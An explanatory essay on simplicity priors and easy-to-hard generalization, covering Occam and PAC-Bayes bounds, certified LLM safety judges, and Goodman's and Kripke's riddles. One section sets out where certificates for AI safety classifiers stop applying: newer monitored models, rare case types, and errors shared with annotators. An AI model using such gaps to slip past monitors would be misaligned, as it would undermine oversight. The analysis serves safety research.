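# Simplicity priors and which hypothesis easy training data selects

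## Many rules fit the easy examples

A simplicity prior is a weighting of hypotheses that a learner holds before it sees any data and that favors simpler ones. It formalizes Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. The prior matters most on problems the training data don't cover. A learner trained only on easy problems can fit them perfectly with many different rules that give different answers on hard problems, so something other than the data has to determine which rule it learns. A common hope is that simplicity determines this, and that the simplest rule that fits is also the one the trainers wanted.

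A hypothesis, or rule, is a function from inputs to answers that a learner might compute. It is consistent if it gives the right label on every training example. Easy cases are those that have reliable labels and are used in training. Hard cases lie outside that set, but people will still rely on the learner for them. "Hard" here refers to what people can label, which may differ from what is difficult for a machine. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) reports this mismatch in chess puzzles, some of which are easy for people but hard for the models, and vice versa.

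### Training where people can check

This question matters for AI because developers want to train systems on problems that people can check and then use them on problems that people can't. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines plans to have AI agents do AI safety research. Much of that research lacks clear success criteria, and human judgement about it is systematically flawed, so a reviewer's approval does not show that the work is correct. Developers could instead train the agents on a related task that people can supervise. For example, they might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that the skill carries over to designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. But nobody can directly measure whether it has carried over, because that would require scoring the hard task.

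Researchers study generalization from easy to hard problems by using hard problems whose answers they know but withhold from the learner. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) uses competition mathematics problems sorted into five levels of difficulty. The training data include questions, worked solutions and answers for levels 1 to 3, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. Results on real questions can be encouraging. Hase and colleagues, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), found that easy data recovered 70–100% of the benefit of training on hard data. However, such tests need hard questions with known answers, so they can't include unsolved scientific problems.

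In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sorts questions into four groups: those people answer quickly, those they answer with careful thought, those on which careful people make mistakes that a very thorough analysis can catch, and those people never get right. Training can cover the first three groups. Christiano argues that moving to the fourth is a jump to a new kind of question, and that a developer has only a few earlier jumps like it to learn from, however many questions each group contains.

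### Five-bit strings

A toy example shows how many rules can fit the easy cases. The inputs are the 32 possible strings of five bits, such as 01100. The trainers want the learner to answer 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. They label all sixteen easy cases, which are the strings with at most two ones. The other sixteen strings have three or more ones and no labels.

A rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 32 strings, so there are 2^32 possible rules, about 4.3 billion. The easy labels fix sixteen of these answers and leave the other sixteen free, so 2^16 = 65,536 rules fit all the easy labels. For any given hard string, half of these rules assign 1 and half assign 0.

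Three of the consistent rules stand for the outcomes that matter in practice:

| Ones in the string | Number of strings | In training? | "The number of ones is odd" | "Exactly one bit is on" | What the labeller would say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | no | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | no | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | no | 1 | 0 | 1 |

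"The number of ones is odd" is the intended rule, the general rule that the trainers want, correct on easy and hard cases alike.

"Exactly one bit is on" is a shortcut, a rule that matches the intended one on easy cases through a feature that stops working on hard ones. Among strings with at most two ones, the only possible odd count is one, so checking for a single one gives the same answer as checking for an odd count. The shortcut fails on strings with three or five ones, which make up 11 of the 16 hard strings.

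The last column is a model of human answers, a rule that outputs what the labeller would say, including where the labeller is wrong. Suppose that the labeller counts reliably up to two, loses count after that, and then says "odd" out of habit. A learner that predicts this person gets every easy string right and goes wrong on the five strings with four ones. (Had the habit been to say "even", the model of human answers and the shortcut would have been the same function on all 32 strings. The kinds can overlap.)

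In *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano describes the same ambiguity in training a system to answer questions about the world. The trainers use only questions that people can answer reliably, and hope the system learns to honestly report the information it has. Christiano calls this the intended policy. A system that predicts what a human would answer scores just as well in training, but fails on questions that a human could not have answered alone.

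The sixteen easy strings are an ambiguous training set, meaning that two named rules both fit them perfectly but give different answers on a separate test set. The strings also help distinguish two kinds of success that are often both called "generalization". Same-distribution generalization is accuracy on new cases from the source that produced the training cases. If that source yields only easy strings, all 65,536 consistent rules are perfectly accurate on new cases from it. Extrapolation is accuracy on cases of a kind that the source never or almost never produces. Here, the same 65,536 rules range from getting all sixteen such cases right to getting none right.

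### More easy data leave the odds unchanged

It is natural to think that a larger training set would help. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of data, shows that it does not help with this particular choice. Let A and B be two hypotheses that give the same answer on every easy case, and let D be a set of n labelled easy cases. Then

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)].

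The left side gives the posterior odds, the odds between A and B after the data. The first factor on the right gives the prior odds, and the second compares how probable each hypothesis makes the observed labels (the likelihoods). The derivation assumes that neither hypothesis affects which inputs appear. If the labels are free of error and both hypotheses are consistent with them, both likelihoods equal 1. If each label has a small chance ε of being wrong, and m of the n labels contradict A, then the same m labels contradict B, because A and B give identical answers on all n inputs. Both likelihoods are then ε^m (1 − ε)^(n − m). The ratio is 1 in either case, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds for any n.

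The easy data cut the number of possible rules from 4.3 billion to 65,536, but they don't favour any of the remaining rules over the others. A single hard example can help distinguish the intended rule from the shortcut. If the trainers add the string 11100 with the label 1, an error-free label eliminates the shortcut, while a label with a 10% chance of error multiplies the odds in favour of the intended rule over the shortcut by nine.

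Priors "wash out" as evidence accumulates only when the evidence favours one hypothesis over another, and easy cases never favour A over B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* entry gives this result, which statisticians often find reassuring, but also points out that for any body of evidence one can invent many hypotheses that entail all of it. Those hypotheses all have a likelihood of 1, so only their priors can distinguish them.

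Equal odds are also the better case for the intended rule when its rival is a model of human answers, because any of the labeller's mistakes that get into the training set count as evidence for the rival. A single string with four ones that the confused labeller marks "odd" makes the intended rule inconsistent with the data. Christiano gives predictable errors of this sort as a reason why predicting humans might do better in training than answering honestly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives labels that are good on easy examples and poor on hard ones as a natural example of a systematic error that a strong model can learn to copy.

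A neural network has an inductive bias in place of an explicit prior. This bias is whatever leads it to learn one hypothesis rather than another that also fits the training data, including its architecture, its optimiser (the procedure that adjusts its connection weights) and its earlier training. Some biases make certain functions impossible to learn, but that can't be the main way bias works in large networks, which can fit almost anything. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which standard image networks learned randomly assigned labels almost perfectly.

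The alternative is to prefer some solutions without ruling any out, which Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls a soft inductive bias. Wilson's running example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of its term. If the data points lie on a straight line, countless settings of the coefficients fit them all, but the straight line has the smallest penalty, so the procedure returns it. The designer chose that penalty, whereas in deep learning the preference is mostly a by-product of the training method, and researchers need theory and experiment to find out which solutions it favours.

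### What "simple" can mean

The most developed account of simplicity measures it by description length, the number of bits it takes to write something down in a chosen language. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares two sequences of 10,000 bits. One repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. The other comes from tosses of a fair coin, and with overwhelming probability no program that prints it is much shorter than the sequence.

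The ideal form of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an object or, for a hypothesis, computes its answers. No algorithm can compute K in general. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant, but for an object as small as a rule on five-bit strings, that constant can be larger than the differences in K between the rules being compared. In Python, the intended rule is `sum(x)%2` and the shortcut is `sum(x)==1`. The intended rule is one character shorter, which is too small a difference to show which rule is simpler.

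Kolmogorov complexity gives a simplicity prior if each hypothesis h has a weight proportional to 2^−K(h), so that every extra bit halves the weight. (The total weight is finite as long as no valid program is the beginning of another.) Suppose the intended rule takes 20 bits and the shortcut takes 17. The prior odds are then eight to one for the shortcut, and the odds are still eight to one after a million easy examples because both rules predict those examples equally well.

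Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, a learner chooses the hypothesis H that minimises L(H) + L(D | H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number needed to describe the data given the hypothesis. A complicated curve through every point makes the first term large, while a crude line that misses most of the points makes the second large. MDL is closely related to Bayes' rule. *Applying MDL to Learning Best Model Granularity* shows that maximising P(H | D) is the same as minimising −log P(H) − log P(D | H), and under the prior 2^−K the first of these terms is K(H), up to a constant. If two rules agree on all the easy data, the second term is the same for both, so MDL selects the rule with the shorter description.

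Whether shortness deserves this much trust is disputed. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, examines the best-known theory built on such a prior, an idealised method for predicting the next bit of a sequence. The method eventually predicts every computable sequence correctly, which Sterkenburg attributes to its giving every computable possibility some weight. The proof doesn't depend on giving shorter ones more weight. The method can recover from poor initial weights because each new bit of the sequence corrects them. A learner that never sees a hard label gets no such correction, so its initial weights determine which of the rules that fit the easy examples it favours.

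Researchers also use "simple" for several properties other than short description:

- Small weights: the network's connection weights are close to zero, as measured by, say, the sum of their squares.
- Low degree: the rule is a polynomial in the input bits whose terms each multiply only a few bits together.
- Low sensitivity: flipping one bit of the input seldom changes the answer.
- Fast computation: the rule needs few steps to produce its answer.

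Other measures of simplicity can conflict with description length and with one another. A short program prints the digits of π, but it takes a very long time to reach the trillionth. The family of curves sin(αx) has only one adjustable number, α, yet Sterkenburg and colleagues note that it is flexible without limit. For any number of suitably placed points, and any way of giving each point one of two labels, some value of α reproduces the labels. The intended rule on five-bit strings is another example. It fits in eight characters of Python, but flipping any bit of any string reverses its answer.

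## What an Occam bound guarantees, and where the guarantee stops

Occam bounds are theorems showing that if a hypothesis has a short description and fits many examples, it will probably also do well on new examples from the same distribution. They are the most rigorous argument available for trusting simple rules, but they don't cover examples from other distributions, and the short proof shows why.

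### Deriving the bound

Suppose a source produces labelled cases, and the learner sees m of them, drawn independently. The training error R̂(h) of a hypothesis h is the fraction of those m cases that it gets wrong. Its true error R(h) is the probability that it gets a new case from the source wrong. For a hypothesis that someone picked before drawing the cases, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the training error is likely to fall below the true error:

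P( R(h) ≥ R̂(h) + t ) ≤ exp(−2mt²).

With 10,000 cases, the chance of a gap of two percentage points or more is at most about 1 in 3,000.

A learner picks its hypothesis after seeing the data, and a search through many hypotheses can turn up one that fits by luck. If 1,024 people each toss a fair coin ten times, the chance that at least one of them gets ten heads is about 63%, even though each person's own chance is 1 in 1,024. The guarantee therefore has to hold for all hypotheses at once. To get this, we use the union bound, which is the fact that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

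The proof that Wilson gives allots each hypothesis its own margin t(h). Let P(h) be the prior weight of h, and let δ be the overall risk of failure that we accept. The margin is chosen so that h has at most a P(h)δ chance of exceeding it:

exp(−2m t(h)²) = P(h) δ, so t(h) = √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ].

The prior weights add up to at most 1, so these chances add up to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis stays within its margin, including whichever one the learner picks. If the prior is the simplicity prior 2^−K, then ln(1/P(h)) is K ln 2, and the result is

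R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[ (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ].

For a hypothesis of K = 1,000 bits, with m = 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, K ln 2 is about 693 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. Dividing their sum by 2m = 20,000 gives 0.035, and the square root of that, the margin, is about 0.187. If the hypothesis makes no training errors, its true error is at most 19%, with 95% confidence. Lowering δ to one in a million only raises the margin to 0.188. Lengthening the hypothesis can raise it much more. At about 28,850 bits, less than four kilobytes, the margin reaches 1 and the bound is vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out.

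The original theorem, in *Occam's Razor* by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth (1987), covers hypotheses that fit every training label. A hypothesis with true error above t gets all m independent cases right with probability at most (1 − t)^m, which is less than exp(−tm). Dividing the risk by prior weight, as before, bounds the true error by (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m, or about 7% in the example.

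K can't be computed, but the size of any working encoding of the hypothesis is an upper limit on K, so in practice that size can be used instead. Wilson's method is to train a network, measure its training error, and use the size of the stored file, plus a small correction, in place of K.

The proof requires only a prior that was fixed before anyone saw the data. It doesn't assume that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true, and the learner itself need not use the prior. There are few short descriptions, so a hypothesis that has one is unlikely to fit by luck. If a list of 1,024 hypotheses is drawn up in advance, ten bits are enough to specify any of them, however convoluted it is. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) use this to show that choosing among many candidates weakens the guarantee only slightly. With 20,000 validation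 examples, one can choose among 100 million models and still be 99% confident that validation and test error differ by less than 3.4 percentage points.

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the result to a learner that returns a probability distribution Q over hypotheses. The term K ln 2 gives way to the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior P,

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(h) ln( Q(h)/P(h) ),

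which measures how far training has moved the distribution. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, give McAllester's version, where the margin on the average error under Q is √[ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ) + 2) / (2m − 1) ]. If Q puts all its weight on one hypothesis, the divergence is just ln(1/P(h)), as before. If Q is spread evenly over 2^100 hypotheses of 1,000 bits each, the divergence is 900 ln 2. The learner saves 100 bits because it doesn't matter which of them it returns.

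### Rare and absent hard cases

All of this concerns the average error over the source. Suppose a fraction p of the source's cases are hard. Then

R(h) = p × (error on hard cases) + (1 − p) × (error on easy cases).

The second term can't be negative, so if B is the bound on R(h), the error on hard cases is at most B/p. With p = 0.01, this limit is 19 for B = 0.19 and 7 for the tighter bound of B = 0.07. Neither is informative, because an error rate can't exceed 1. If p = 0, the first term is zero regardless of the error on hard cases, so the bound doesn't limit that error.

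Adding more data from the same source is an inefficient way to guarantee low error on hard cases, even when p is above zero. To guarantee less than 10% error on them at p = 0.01, the bound on overall error has to be 0.001. For a 1,000-bit hypothesis that fits all the training data, this takes about 700,000 examples, of which about 7,000 would be hard. Developers can get the same guarantee at 95% confidence by setting aside 29 labelled hard cases, if the finished hypothesis gets all of them right, but reliable labels for those cases are difficult to get.

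The five-bit strings from the previous section show the extreme case. The Python expression `sum(x)in(1,4)` gives 1 if the string has one or four ones. It agrees with the intended rule on all sixteen easy strings and is wrong on all sixteen hard ones. It has 13 characters, and so does the intended rule, `sum(x)%2`, if we pad it with five spaces, which Python ignores. At eight bits per character, both rules take 104 bits. After 10,000 random draws from the easy strings, both have zero training error, and the general bound limits the true error of each to at most 6.1%. Both guarantees are correct, because they apply only to strings drawn from that same source, on which neither rule makes errors.

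"Error" in these bounds also means disagreement with the source's labels. If the source includes hard cases that people mislabel, the bound limits how often the hypothesis disagrees with their labels. A hypothesis that predicts those labels perfectly has zero true error, even though some of them are wrong.

### Certificates for real networks

For a long time such bounds were vacuous for neural networks, whose weights take millions of bits or more to write down. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues got around this by looking for networks with much shorter descriptions. They restricted training to a small random subspace by computing the network's D weights as θ = θ₀ + Pw, where θ₀ is the random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix, and w is a much shorter list of trainable numbers. They then rounded the entries of w to a few levels and gave the common levels shorter codes. Because θ₀ and P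 were fixed in advance, only w and the levels needed describing.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes where guessing gives 90% error, Lotfi and colleagues certified an error of at most 58.2% using a prior chosen independently of the data. Fitting the prior to part of the training data first lowered the bound to 16.6%, which Wilson cites as evidence that these bounds can be surprisingly tight. But Lotfi and colleagues found that testing the fitted prior on the remaining data gave a similarly strong guarantee. They consider the bounds with a data-independent prior more informative about why networks generalize.

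Language models posed a further problem because the words in a text are not independent. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) treated whole documents as the independent samples and mixed a little of the uniform distribution into each prediction to keep the loss on any document finite. This gave the first non-vacuous bounds for the pretraining of large language models, including models with over 800 million parameters.

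In the most recent work, *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) certify judges that classify text, usually a prompt together with another model's response, as safe or unsafe. They start from existing safety classifiers with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and keep these frozen. The frozen model adds no bits to the description length because it was fixed before the certification data were drawn, so only the adaptation to the new data has to be described.

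That adaptation can be tiny. In the smallest version, each layer of the model gets one trainable number, which scales a fixed change to the layer's weights. Rounded to two bits each, these numbers take 64 bits for a model with 32 layers. Decoding them also requires a 16-bit scale factor. Lamb and colleagues use one factor for all layers, so the total is 80 bits instead of the 576 needed with one factor per layer. The random seed and the length of the code add some more bits. With 80 bits and 792 examples, the simple formula above gives a margin of 0.19, about the same as for 1,000 bits and 10,000 examples. Lamb and colleagues use a somewhat tighter PAC-Bayes bound.

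The table shows the ranges across five judges at 95% confidence. The last column shows LoRA at its best setting for each judge. LoRA is a standard fine-tuning method that trains a larger set of added weights.

| Benchmark | Labelled examples | Certified error, compact judge | Test error, compact judge | Test error, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | 8.7–11.2% |
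| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 14.0–14.6% |

On BeaverTails the certificates are close to the measured error. The LoRA judges make fewer mistakes on every benchmark, but all of their certificates are vacuous. Their descriptions on BeaverTails run from 0.8 million to 28 million bits. A better certificate therefore doesn't mean a better judge. On the two smallest benchmarks, setting aside about a tenth of the data as an ordinary test set gave a tighter guarantee than the PAC-Bayes bound.

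The certificates assume that the labelled examples and the deployment cases are independent draws from one distribution. That distribution depends on the prompts, the model that writes the responses, and that model's system prompt and sampling settings. The BeaverTails responses come from Alpaca-7B, a small, old model, so the certificate doesn't apply to a judge that monitors a newer one. The Egida responses come from a mixture of ten models, and the certificate doesn't apply even to one of the ten on its own. Lamb and colleagues say that after any such change the certificate must be recomputed on labelled examples from the new distribution, but those labels are missing for hard cases.

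The division by p also applies to subsets of the certified distribution. Even under the best BeaverTails certificate, 16.9%, a judge could be wrong on every case of a type that makes up less than 16.9% of the data. Errors are also measured against human judgements. On Egida, each label is the majority vote of five annotators, so when a judge makes the same mistake as the majority, it is counted as correct.

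### Simple classes and simple models

Researchers disagree about whether such bounds explain why neural networks generalize. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the appeal to Occam's razor has changed its meaning. In classical learning theory, simplicity is a property of the whole class of hypotheses a learner can return. Its measure is capacity, which for two labels is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. The central theorem is that training error is a reliable guide to true error for all hypotheses in the class at once, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the capacity is finite. The guarantee is stronger when the capacity is lower.

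The bound is a reason to use a small class even if the world is complicated. A class made up entirely of convoluted hypotheses gets the same guarantee as an equally small class of simple ones.

The theorem gives no useful guarantee for large neural networks, even if we count only the functions that training can reach. Zhang and colleagues trained such networks on random labels and found training error close to zero. If training could reach only a small, simple set of functions, that error would have been high, like the true error.

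Newer accounts look instead at the individual model that training finds, which may have small weights, be smooth, or have a short description, and present the preference for such models as Occam's razor. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that they know of no theorem connecting these properties of a single model to good generalization, as there is for the capacity of a class. The description length of a single hypothesis also depends on the language used to write it down. In their view, the word "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like a familiar principle of method.

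Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that Occam bounds depend on a prior, and are only tight if the models that fit the data happen to be short under that prior, which depends on the learning problem. This is their answer to the apparent counterexample that K belongs to an individual hypothesis. The derivation above supports their reading, because it works for any prior, including one that gives the most weight to the most convoluted hypotheses. The certificates remain valid, since the bound holds once someone has found a short hypothesis that fits. But the bound doesn't explain why training on photographs should produce a short hypothesis.

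### No free lunch and low-complexity data

Wilson and Goldblum and colleagues respond to the no-free-lunch theorem by arguing that real data are simple and that neural networks happen to favor simple rules. In Wolpert's version of the theorem, every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen cases across all possible ways of assigning two labels. In the five-bit example, if each of the consistent rules were equally likely to be true, any learner would get eight of the sixteen hard strings right on average, whatever its preferences. People often take the theorem to mean that each kind of problem needs its own specially designed learner.

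Goldblum and colleagues respond that averaging over all labellings mostly means averaging over noise, because almost all labellings are incompressible. They prove a version of the theorem in terms of compression. A classifier that predicts labels better than chance can also compress them, by giving short codes to the labels it considers likely. But random labels can almost never be compressed once the classifier's own description is counted in the compressed file. So a classifier can only do better than chance on random labels if its description takes up roughly as much space as it saves. With enough data, no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing on such labels.

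Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real image and tabular datasets, and most sets of labels became far shorter than random labels could. They also converted tables, on subjects such as flight delays and advertisement clicks, into images with one pixel per column, and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks did well even though the arrangement of the pixels was meaningless, and an Occam bound accounted for most of their accuracy. In other experiments, language models, even untrained ones, favoured low-complexity sequences. Goldblum and colleagues think these results together explain why one architecture can work on so many different problems.

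Wilson adds that larger networks often compress to shorter descriptions than smaller ones, which would explain why adding parameters can help. Wilson calls why they compress better an open question.

Both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about whether "real data are simple" is an established fact. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider it an assumption that still needs justification, perhaps a different one for each domain. They cite Teney and colleagues, who argue that the simplicity bias of standard networks suits image classification but is a poor fit for tables of data. This doesn't strictly contradict the experiment with the rearranged tables, since a network can do well on a task even if another bias would do better.

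The low-complexity argument gives limited help in choosing between rules that agree on easy cases. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish the failures that no-free-lunch theorems describe from failures on test cases outside the training distribution, and their evidence comes from cases that somebody was able to label. The problem remains even if hard cases also follow a simple rule. Of the 65,536 rules that fit the easy strings, only eight depend solely on the number of ones. All eight have short programs, which just list the counts that get the answer 1. They include the intended rule, the shortcut, the model of human answers and `sum(x)in(1,4)`. A general preference for low complexity would discard more than 65,000 rules but leave the answer to every hard string open, because four of the eight rules give 1 and four give 0 for each of those strings.

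A learner may also be unable to use the shortest rule. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, do a limited amount of computation on each input, so they cannot carry out many short algorithms that would generalize well. They cite experiments in which transformers learned shortcuts instead.

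## Grue and quus, or why simplicity depends on the language

In Python, the intended rule in the five-bit example was one character shorter than the shortcut. In a language with a built-in command for "exactly one bit is on", the shortcut would be shorter. The philosopher Nelson Goodman described this dependence on language in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954), before anyone had defined Kolmogorov complexity, using the colour of emeralds as his example.

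### Green and grue

Only some generalizations gain support from their instances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* entry, finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son doesn't support the claim that every man in the room is. The two inferences have the same grammatical form, so the difference must lie in the predicates. Goodman called a predicate projectible if we can legitimately extend it from examined cases to unexamined ones.

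Goodman invented the predicate "grue" to show how hard it is to say which predicates are projectible. For some future time t, an object is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. This definition does not require any object to change colour. "Bleen" is defined the same way with the colours swapped.

Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" are both consistent with this evidence and make it equally probable. They make different predictions about the first emerald dug up after t, which will be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

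An obvious reply is that the definition of grue mentions a date and the definition of green does not. In 1947 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed limiting induction to predicates whose definitions mention no particular time or place. But whether a definition mentions a date depends on which words the speaker starts with:

| Word | Speaker with "green" and "blue" as basic words | Speaker with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words |
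|---|---|---|
| green | basic | grue if examined before t, otherwise bleen |
| blue | basic | bleen if examined before t, otherwise grue |
| grue | green if examined before t, otherwise blue | basic |
| bleen | blue if examined before t, otherwise green | basic |

For the speaker in the last column, green is the artificial predicate, whose definition includes a date. The two columns have the same structure, so no test based only on the form of the definitions can favour green.

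### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains a similar example from arithmetic. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, gives the definition of Kripke's function, which is called quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, describes someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 and now meets the problem 68 + 57. The answer is 125 if "+" means plus, and 5 if it means quus. Kripke's sceptic asks what in the person's past makes it true that they meant plus, since every sum they have done fits both functions. That question is about meaning, but we can also ask which of the two functions a learner trained on small sums will compute on large ones.

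The green and grue hypotheses make different predictions only about emeralds first examined after a date t, so anyone who waits until t can examine a new emerald and find out which was right. Waiting does not help a learner who only ever sees small sums, because plus and quus differ only on harder problems, those with a number of 57 or more. There are 57 × 57 = 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56, and both functions fit all of them, however many times the learner studies them.

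The riddle takes this form when people train a learner on easy problems and use it on hard ones. A model of human answers can behave like quus, giving correct answers up to the labeller's limit and wrong ones beyond it, as with the five-bit labeller who loses count after two.

The symmetry between green and grue carries over too. Define a partner function, quint, which gives 5 when both numbers are less than 57 and their ordinary sum otherwise. Then

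x + y = x quus y if x and y are both less than 57, and x quint y otherwise.

For a speaker whose basic operations are quus and quint, plus is the strange function that switches at 57.

### The invariance theorem

The standard reply from the theory of Kolmogorov complexity is that the choice of language matters only up to a constant. Let P and Q be two universal programming languages, meaning that each can express any computation. Let K_P(x) and K_Q(x) be the lengths of the shortest programs for x in each. The invariance theorem states that there is a number c, which depends on P and Q but not on x, such that

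|K_P(x) − K_Q(x)| ≤ c for every x.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, explains that c is the length of an interpreter, a program in one language that runs programs written in the other. Putting a Q-interpreter written in P in front of the shortest Q-program for x gives a P-program for x. Its length is K_Q(x) plus the length of the interpreter, so K_P(x) can't be greater than that. Swapping the languages gives the other half of the inequality.

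The constant is negligible for an object with a very long description, but choosing a rule means comparing two descriptions, and both may be short. If the description of plus is c bits longer in the new language and the description of quus is c bits shorter, the gap between them changes by 2c. The theorem guarantees that two languages rank a pair of rules in the same order only if the gap in one of the languages is more than 2c.

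Suppose the basic operations are plus and "always 5" in language A, and quus and quint in language B. Suppose also that naming a basic operation takes 4 bits in either language, and the clause "if both numbers are less than 57, ..., otherwise ..." takes 16. Quus then takes 4 + 16 + 4 = 24 bits in A. Plus also takes 24 bits in B, where it is defined as quus if both numbers are less than 57 and quint otherwise.

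| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of plus | 4 bits | 24 bits |
| Length of quus | 24 bits | 4 bits |
| Prior odds, plus to quus | 1,048,576 to 1 | 1 to 1,048,576 |

The simplicity prior gives these odds for a difference of 20 bits. To translate B into A, we define quus and quint in A, which takes 24 bits each, and attach the names, which takes perhaps 12 more. That gives c = 60, and translating A into B takes the same number of bits. Each rule's length differs by only 20 bits between the languages, well within the limit c, but this is enough to reverse the ranking.

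In many learning problems, the data would soon outweigh this prior. If the learner also saw large sums, with a 10% chance of error in each label, seven labels that agreed with plus would overcome odds of a million to one. But plus and quus give the same answers to small sums, so a learner that uses B and sees only small sums will always favour quus by a million to one.

Measuring the simplicity of hypotheses in a real programming language, such as Python, gives a definite ranking, but it assumes that Python's built-in operations suit the problem.

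### Entrenchment

Goodman's own solution appeals to the history of our language. People have used "green" in many past predictions and "grue" in almost none, which makes "green" better entrenched. When two hypotheses have the same record of success but conflict about new cases, the one with the better entrenched predicates overrides the other. Goodman calls a hypothesis projectible if some examined cases support it, none contradict it, some cases remain unexamined, and every conflicting hypothesis is overridden.

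This breaks the symmetry because, although the two columns of the table look alike, only one describes a language that people have spoken. It does so by assuming that our existing vocabulary is a good guide. Buckner (2020) notes in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that entrenchment might reflect only historical accident.

Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, objects that nobody has said how to measure entrenchment. It is unclear when a past hypothesis counts as the same as a present one, or whether an experiment repeated at home thousands of times a day counts for as much as one that took CERN twenty years to prepare. Even in clear cases the rule can give the wrong answer, because an old theory with many ad hoc corrections is better entrenched than a simple new theory that needs none.

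Entrenchment also helps little with shortcuts, because most of them use familiar predicates. "The number of ones is odd" and "exactly one bit is on" are both ordinary English. When two such hypotheses conflict and neither is overridden, Goodman's definitions make both nonprojectible, so his theory supports neither.

Quus raises a further difficulty, because we can only say that plus is better entrenched if we know that people were using plus in the past. Real people have added plenty of large numbers, so their record favours plus. But if a learner has only seen small sums, its record contains exactly as many uses of quus as of plus.

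### Natural kinds

In 1969, the philosopher W. V. Quine tried to explain why our familiar predicates work. He used the idea of a natural kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) entry defines as a grouping that reflects the structure of the world rather than human interests. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine says that our sense of similarity is part of what we inherit as animals. He says natural selection presumably produced it, insofar as it fits the regularities of nature well enough for our simple predictions to succeed. Science later replaces it with more objective standards of similarity.

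Green things look alike to us because noticing green things helped our ancestors survive. This is a better reason to trust "green" than habit, although it relies on evolutionary biology, which itself rests on induction. Buckner calls the resulting justification defeasible, meaning further evidence could overturn it.

Natural selection also has the same limitation as training on easy cases. It could remove creatures whose categories failed in situations they met, but it could not separate green from grue for a future date t, because an animal that tracks one also tracks the other until then. It also could not prepare us for problems unlike any our ancestors faced.

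Scorzato argues that natural kinds would not settle the matter even if we could identify them. Quarks are central to physics, but it is hard to say what makes "quark" more natural than many grue-like concepts, except that it appears in our best theories. One can also build an absurd theory entirely from natural kinds by stating a crude general law and adding a long list of exceptions. Quus is like this, since its definition uses only ordinary concepts such as addition, "less than" and the number 5.

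### The number of hypotheses

Aaronson's reply separates the length of a particular hypothesis from the size of the class it comes from. For a class H of |H| equally weighted hypotheses, the Occam bound for rules that fit every training label amounts to a requirement of about

m = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ)

random examples for an error rate of at most ε, with a risk δ of failure. Renaming the hypotheses does not change how many there are, so the guarantee is the same for a speaker of green and a speaker of grue.

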